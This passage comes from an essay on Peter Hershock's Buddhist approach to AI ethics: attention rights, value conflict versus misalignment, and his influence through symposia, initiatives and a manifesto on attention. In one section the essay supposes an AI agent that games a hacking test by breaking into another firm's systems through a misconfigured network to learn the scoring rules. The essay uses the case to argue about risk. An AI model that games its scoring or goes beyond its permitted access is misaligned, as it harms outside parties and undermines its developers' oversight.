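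Even where a test is possible, the company has little reason to run it, since a rival that delivers finished drafts will probably win her business. *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention* (Fortney, 2025) provides an argument for requiring the company to run one. Mark Fortney, of Dalhousie University in Canada, builds on earlier work on the rights to direct one's attention as one wishes and to be free from distraction. Drawing on texts from Mahāyāna and from Theravāda, the branch of Buddhism most common in Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, he argues for a third right, the right to strengthen our "ordinarily weak" capacity to control attention.

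Hershock also holds that people must train their attention, but he presents this mainly as work for them to take up. A right would give the charity worker a claim on somebody. On a modest reading, the company would only have to avoid obstructing her, perhaps by offering a setting that let her do the writing herself. A more demanding reading would require schools or governments to provide the training. The phrase "ordinarily weak" also complicates Hershock's account. If attention is weak to begin with, companies exploit the weakness but did not create it, and banning their most distracting products would not cure it.

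In a 2026 article in the Journal of Buddhist Ethics, Indrajith P. Karunanayaka is more specific than Hershock about who is responsible. Karunanayaka accepts that current AI has no intentions and so is not a moral agent. But AI shapes its users' habits and choices over time, and people may respond to a chatbot's text as if a speaker had meant it, even when they know better. Karunanayaka applies the idea of "preparatory action" from the Buddhist monastic code and concludes that engineers bear a specific responsibility for systems that shape what users will later intend. If an engineer made an AI assistant offer a charity worker a sentence before she had formed a thought, the engineer would have to answer for the effect on what she went on to mean. Hershock could accept this conclusion without giving up anything important, and he could then address his demands to a particular person.

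### Value conflict and misaligned agents

In the 2022 dialogue, Hershock called the amplification of conflicts among human values the "greatest threat" from intelligent technology, ahead of AI's misalignment with those values. He illustrated misalignment with the films *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, but a misaligned system could do harm without taking over the world.

Suppose a company tests an AI agent's hacking skills on computers that should have no internet connection, but someone has set them up wrongly. The agent, trying for a high score, breaks into another firm's systems to find out how the test awards points.

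An accident like this would count against the way Hershock framed the question in 2022, because the agent would not have needed superintelligence to do something its developers did not want. A society that had settled its conflicts of value would still have to stop the agent.

However, the example does not show that misalignment is the greater threat. A human mistake gives the agent its opportunity, and an imagined case is not evidence of how often such things happen. There is also no common scale for comparing a break-in with, say, a decade of worsening political hatred.

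Hershock's side has a good reply. In an essay that draws on his scholarship, the Buddhism & AI Initiative lists agents that stray from a user's purpose among the risks of AI. It calls on people to address conflicts of value as well as AI safety, and warns that a narrow focus on accidents and misuse can "effectively greenlight technological growth". The company in the example could disconnect its test computers, announce a fix, and go on building stronger agents without anyone asking what they are for.

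The reply's weak point is that the essay classes accidents of this kind as risks of tools. The firm whose systems the agent entered had not chosen to use the agent and could not opt out, so by Hershock's own definitions this looks more like a risk of technology. He could easily accept the correction, but it would make it harder to rank misalignment below the dangers he thinks matter most.

He might also say that such an agent reflects its makers' values, since developers who prize high scores may well get models that search for the scoring rules. This is probably partly true. But if every AI failure counts as a conflict of values, no event could show that something else was the greater threat, and the ranking would not help anyone decide how much to spend on monitoring agents.

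By 2025 Hershock was calling the existential risks of superintelligence undeniable, so he may no longer hold the 2022 ranking in its original form. Some of what he wants would help with both dangers. AI & Faith reports that his months in China convinced him of the need to "put the brakes on". Slower development would give engineers more time to make agents reliable and everyone else more time to debate what the agents should do. Companies and governments would first have to agree to slow down, and they disagree partly because they value safety, profit and national power differently.

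## His influence on intercultural AI ethics

Hershock has had most of his influence as an organiser. Since 2019 he has helped to start or run several groups that bring religious and cultural traditions into discussions of AI. Scholars of Buddhism and AI cite him, though often in passing. There is less evidence that he has changed what people argue, and even less that he has changed how anyone builds AI systems.

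### The groups he started or joined

AI & Faith credits Hershock with helping to launch the East-West Center's Humane Artificial Intelligence initiative, which he was directing by 2021. The initiative held a four-day meeting in Honolulu in September 2019. The call for participants, East-West Center's *Symposium on Humane Artificial Intelligence*, invited scholars, business people, policymakers, activists and artists, each of whom was to write three or four pages on how to proceed. The organisers noted that the United States, China and the European Union were already diverging on questions such as data privacy. They wanted participants to treat such differences as "resources", which is the idea behind Hershock's ethical ecosystem.

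The East-West Center's *Humane AI Symposium Series* lists one more meeting, held online in May 2021, on privacy and social cohesion. The initiative also published three working papers in 2020. Hershock wrote two of them, the paper on risk and *Inequality, Social Cohesion and the Post-Pandemic Acceleration of Intelligent Technology*. Cataleta, an Italian lawyer, extracted the third, *The Fragility of Human Rights Facing AI* (2020), from a longer journal article. She argues from human dignity and discrimination law, using examples such as software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and calls for new statutes and treaties. The working papers therefore included an approach quite unlike Hershock's. The University of Hawaiʻi's repository held only these three papers in March 2026, so the paper series appears to have stopped.

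The initiative had a clearer effect on Andre Uhl, who attended the 2019 symposium as a doctoral student at Harvard. Uhl then devised the lecture series that brought Hershock to Harvard in February 2020, and took part in an interfaith working group on AI there. When he introduced Hershock's lecture, Uhl borrowed Hershock's term "ethical singularity" but used it in a different sense, to ask who decides which ethical standards count.

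By 2021 Uhl was a research fellow of the initiative and spoke on a panel about Hershock's new book. According to East-West Center's *Scholars urge a "revolution in human nature"* (2021), Uhl described technology as "a system that amplifies our relationships", which is very close to Hershock's view. He had also founded the IEEE Earth Lab, a group looking for ways to use AI on climate problems. The IEEE is an engineers' association that writes technical standards, so Hershock's ideas could reach engineers through Uhl, but the Center's account mentions no resulting standard or product.

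In January 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published Hershock's essay on Buddhism and AI in a series that also includes Jewish and Islamic contributions. Through the institute he met Chris Scammell, a former chief operating officer of the AI safety company Conjecture (Religion News Service, *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future*, 2025). The two of them and three colleagues launched the Buddhism & AI Initiative in August 2025, with initial funding from the institute.

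Hershock is also a founding member of Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI, according to American University's notice for his 2025 talk, *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?*. In *Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI*, Jundo, a Zen priest whom the group had invited to join, quoted its aim of equipping Buddhist communities to take part in the debate on AI safety. The group may be the Buddhism & AI Initiative under an earlier name. Scammell's launch post, *The Buddhism & AI Initiative*, gives a contact address under the name "engagedbuddhists" but does not mention Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI.

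Many of the same people are involved in these ventures. AI & Faith's *Buddhism* page lists Hershock, Scammell, Alex Sarkissian (another of the Initiative's leaders), Jane Compson and Nikki Mirghafori among its experts. Sarkissian also interviewed Hershock for the site. Compson, as first author, wrote a five-page editorial for the journal *Theology and Science*, *A Middle Path for AI Ethics?* (2025), with Mirghafori, Hershock and Mark Graves. Counting each venture as a separate sign of influence would therefore exaggerate how far Hershock's ideas have spread.

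The Buddhism & AI Initiative has produced the most for people outside that circle. At its launch, it planned to map the field, identify gaps and then raise money for projects. *What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI*, its later summary of its interviews, warns that most of the people interviewed spoke English and that many were already interested in technology. By mid-2026 the Initiative had an expanded map and was preparing for a July summit in Austria, according to its *Our Section of the Wall*. It was also running workshops for Buddhist teachers and communities on how AI affects "attention, intention, agency, and power". Hershock's argument also runs from attention to intention. This overlap is unsurprising because he co-founded the Initiative, but the workshops may bring his ideas to people who will never read his books.

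### The manifesto on attention

Hershock also co-authored a manifesto that resembles his work in many places. In *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (2024), Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues called the attention economy inhumane and proposed a replacement drawn from Buddhist philosophy. The 55 authors also included Hongladarom and Lin. A revised version with 58 authors, *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (2025), appeared in *AI & Society*.

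The manifesto begins with two documents it treats as typical. In a 2001 business book, Thomas Davenport and John Beck treat attention as a resource for companies to harvest. In December 2023 the European Parliament passed a resolution against addictive design, asking for "real choice and autonomy" for users and for companies to switch off attention-seeking features by default. The manifesto supports such measures but calls them defensive. In its view, the Parliament still treats attention as a resource, though one that now belongs to the user, and relies heavily on each person's self-control. The Parliament also never questions the platforms' promise, which the manifesto calls "the free flow of easy gratification", the belief that everything good is a click away.

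Suppose a law required autoplay to be switched off in the app that the woman with the leaking tap was using. Having to press a button before each clip would give her some control back, but she might still think that the best evening is one that takes no effort. The manifesto asks where she got that idea. A liberal could reply that this is not a regulator's concern, since a state can require an off switch without telling adults what to want. The manifesto does not answer this objection directly. It partly avoids it, because it calls for research and cooperation rather than a law about people's desires, and expresses doubt that even well-meant regulation will achieve its aims.

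Their account of attention comes from the eightfold path, an early Buddhist list of practices that includes right speech and right livelihood. Mindfulness, seventh on the list, follows right effort, which consists of encouraging wholesome states of mind and weakening unwholesome ones. That requires judging them, though popular books often present mindfulness as watching one's thoughts without judgment. The authors conclude that Buddhist training in attention is also moral training. They call attention "embedded" because what anyone notices depends on what they value and how they see the world, and over time changes both. They prefer the verb "attending", which can also mean looking after someone, because they want attention to serve the relief of suffering.

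The extension to everyone does not depend on Buddhism. The paper also cites the philosophers Iris Murdoch and Simone Weil, who both thought that learning to pay attention was part of learning to be good.

The manifesto ends with three questions for designers. How can technology help people see that they live in relation to others and are not self-sufficient? How can it make them aware of the moral framework they already follow? How can it strengthen their motivation to attend to suffering? The manifesto says of the answers that "we do not really know". An app that asked users what they had come for before showing them anything would be a small answer to the second question.

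Much of this is also in Hershock, who puts relations before individuals, thinks attention needs training, and complains that technology colonises people's inner lives. The second question is close to what he asks of people in a predicament, while the third, about suffering, is closer to Hongladarom. The manifesto also leaves out a good deal of Hershock, including the terms "ethical singularity", "alignment predicament" and "responsive virtuosity". It mentions political polarisation as a harm but does not take up his central claim about conflicting values.

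The text credits Hershock with very little. It cites his 2021 book in a list of works that apply Buddhism to AI, and his 2023 book, together with one by Hongladarom, for the idea that technology should suit people's long-term needs. It cites another Buddhist writer, Sucitto, for the distinction between *taṇhā* and *chanda*, which Hershock also uses, and a 2023 article by Bombaerts and others for attending as a caring practice.

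Citations may understate Hershock's contribution to the manifesto. It took two and a half years, and one workshop had 20 people in the room and more than 40 online. Gunter Bombaerts and Tom Hannes coordinated the work and wrote up the results, but according to Bombaerts and colleagues, every co-author supplied ideas and pieces of text. The published text does not show whether Hershock shaped the argument in discussion or signed because he already agreed with it.

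Fortney's contribution is easier to trace. He did not co-author the 2024 version, but he had joined by 2025, when the text included a new passage, credited to him, on a right to receive support in strengthening one's attention. The two citations of Hershock did not change.

### Citations outside his circle

One search for Hershock's name on a large preprint server found only the manifesto. This is weak evidence of neglect, because philosophers publish mostly in books and journals that such servers do not hold. Richard's praise for the book is also weak evidence of Hershock's influence, because Hershock co-wrote the article in which it appeared.

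A better test of Hershock's influence is a paper on his subject by someone with no evident tie to him. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025), Ammar Younas, a philosopher in Beijing, argues that ethical values emerge when cultures meet, and so rejects both a single code for everyone and a set of closed moral systems that can only tolerate one another. Younas calls ethical diversity "a resource for ethical innovation". Hershock's symposium had called cultural differences "resources" six years earlier, but Younas does not cite Hershock.

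The similarity does not show that Younas borrowed the idea without acknowledgment. Writers who reject both uniformity and relativism are likely to reach a similar view independently, so other such passages in the manifesto do not necessarily reflect Hershock's influence either.

The two also disagree about the published codes of AI ethics. Using a database of more than 100 sets of principles, Younas finds that they converge on themes such as fairness, transparency and privacy, and takes this as a sign that cultures are already creating an ethic together. Hershock sees much the same agreement but objects that the codes do not rank the values. He has the stronger case here, because Younas relies on the keywords under which the database sorts the principles, and governments can share a keyword while wanting opposite things. Younas accepts that fairness may mean equity in one tradition and social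 harmony in another, but does not say what happens when the two conflict.

Younas cites neither Hongladarom nor Vallor, and the 2024 version of the manifesto doesn't cite Vallor either. Vallor's work has drawn published criticism and a reply, so absence from these two reference lists is little evidence of anyone's standing. Younas does cite a 2022 paper on Buddhism and AI by Thomas Doctor and others, but partly to support a sentence about Confucian philosophy, so a citation does not always show that a paper's argument has been used.

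Hongladarom has reached at least one general audience that Hershock may not have. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarised his *MIT Technology Review* article and suggested that his stress on self-cultivation could make ethical principles easier to act on. The manifesto allows a direct comparison, but the difference is negligible, with three citations for Hongladarom and two for Hershock. Ranking all three thinkers would require citation counts from one database, adjusted because Vallor writes for a much wider field than Buddhist ethics.

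### Rules and machines

It is unclear whether any law, technical standard or AI company document draws on Hershock, and finding out would require searching those documents. At least one text for engineers, the IEEE's guidance *Ethically Aligned Design*, discusses Buddhist ideas of relationship, along with Ubuntu and Shinto ones, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. The report's summary of the guidance mentions a different philosopher, Pak-Hang Wong, in connection with the worry that Western ethics dominates standard-setting. The guidance came out in 2019, two years before Hershock's main book on AI, so it is a poor test of his influence.

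Some people trying to build AI on Buddhist lines credit sources other than Hershock. Emmett Shear, co-founder of the start-up Softmax, has cited the Buddhist teaching of emptiness to explain the company's view of AI agents. Doctor directs a research institute in Nepal whose members propose care as the "driver of intelligence" and a bodhisattva vow for AI. Religion News Service describes both projects without connecting either to Hershock. A Softmax researcher appeared with him in March 2026 on a panel that the Buddhist magazine Tricycle held with the Buddhism & AI Initiative, which shows that they have met but not that he influenced the company's work.

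Few Buddhists of any school have had much effect on AI so far. Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, observes that they mostly use AI and have put far less effort into shaping it. Similarly, Scammell says that Buddhism is less well placed than the Catholic Church to join debates on governing AI.

Hershock's message may add to the difficulty. At the time of the Dalai Lama's October 2025 meeting on AI, where Hershock was a guest speaker, he told Religion News Service that "aligning with human interests is the worst thing possible" from a Buddhist perspective. An engineer can't use that to change the next model, whereas Doctor's bodhisattva vow at least suggests something to try.
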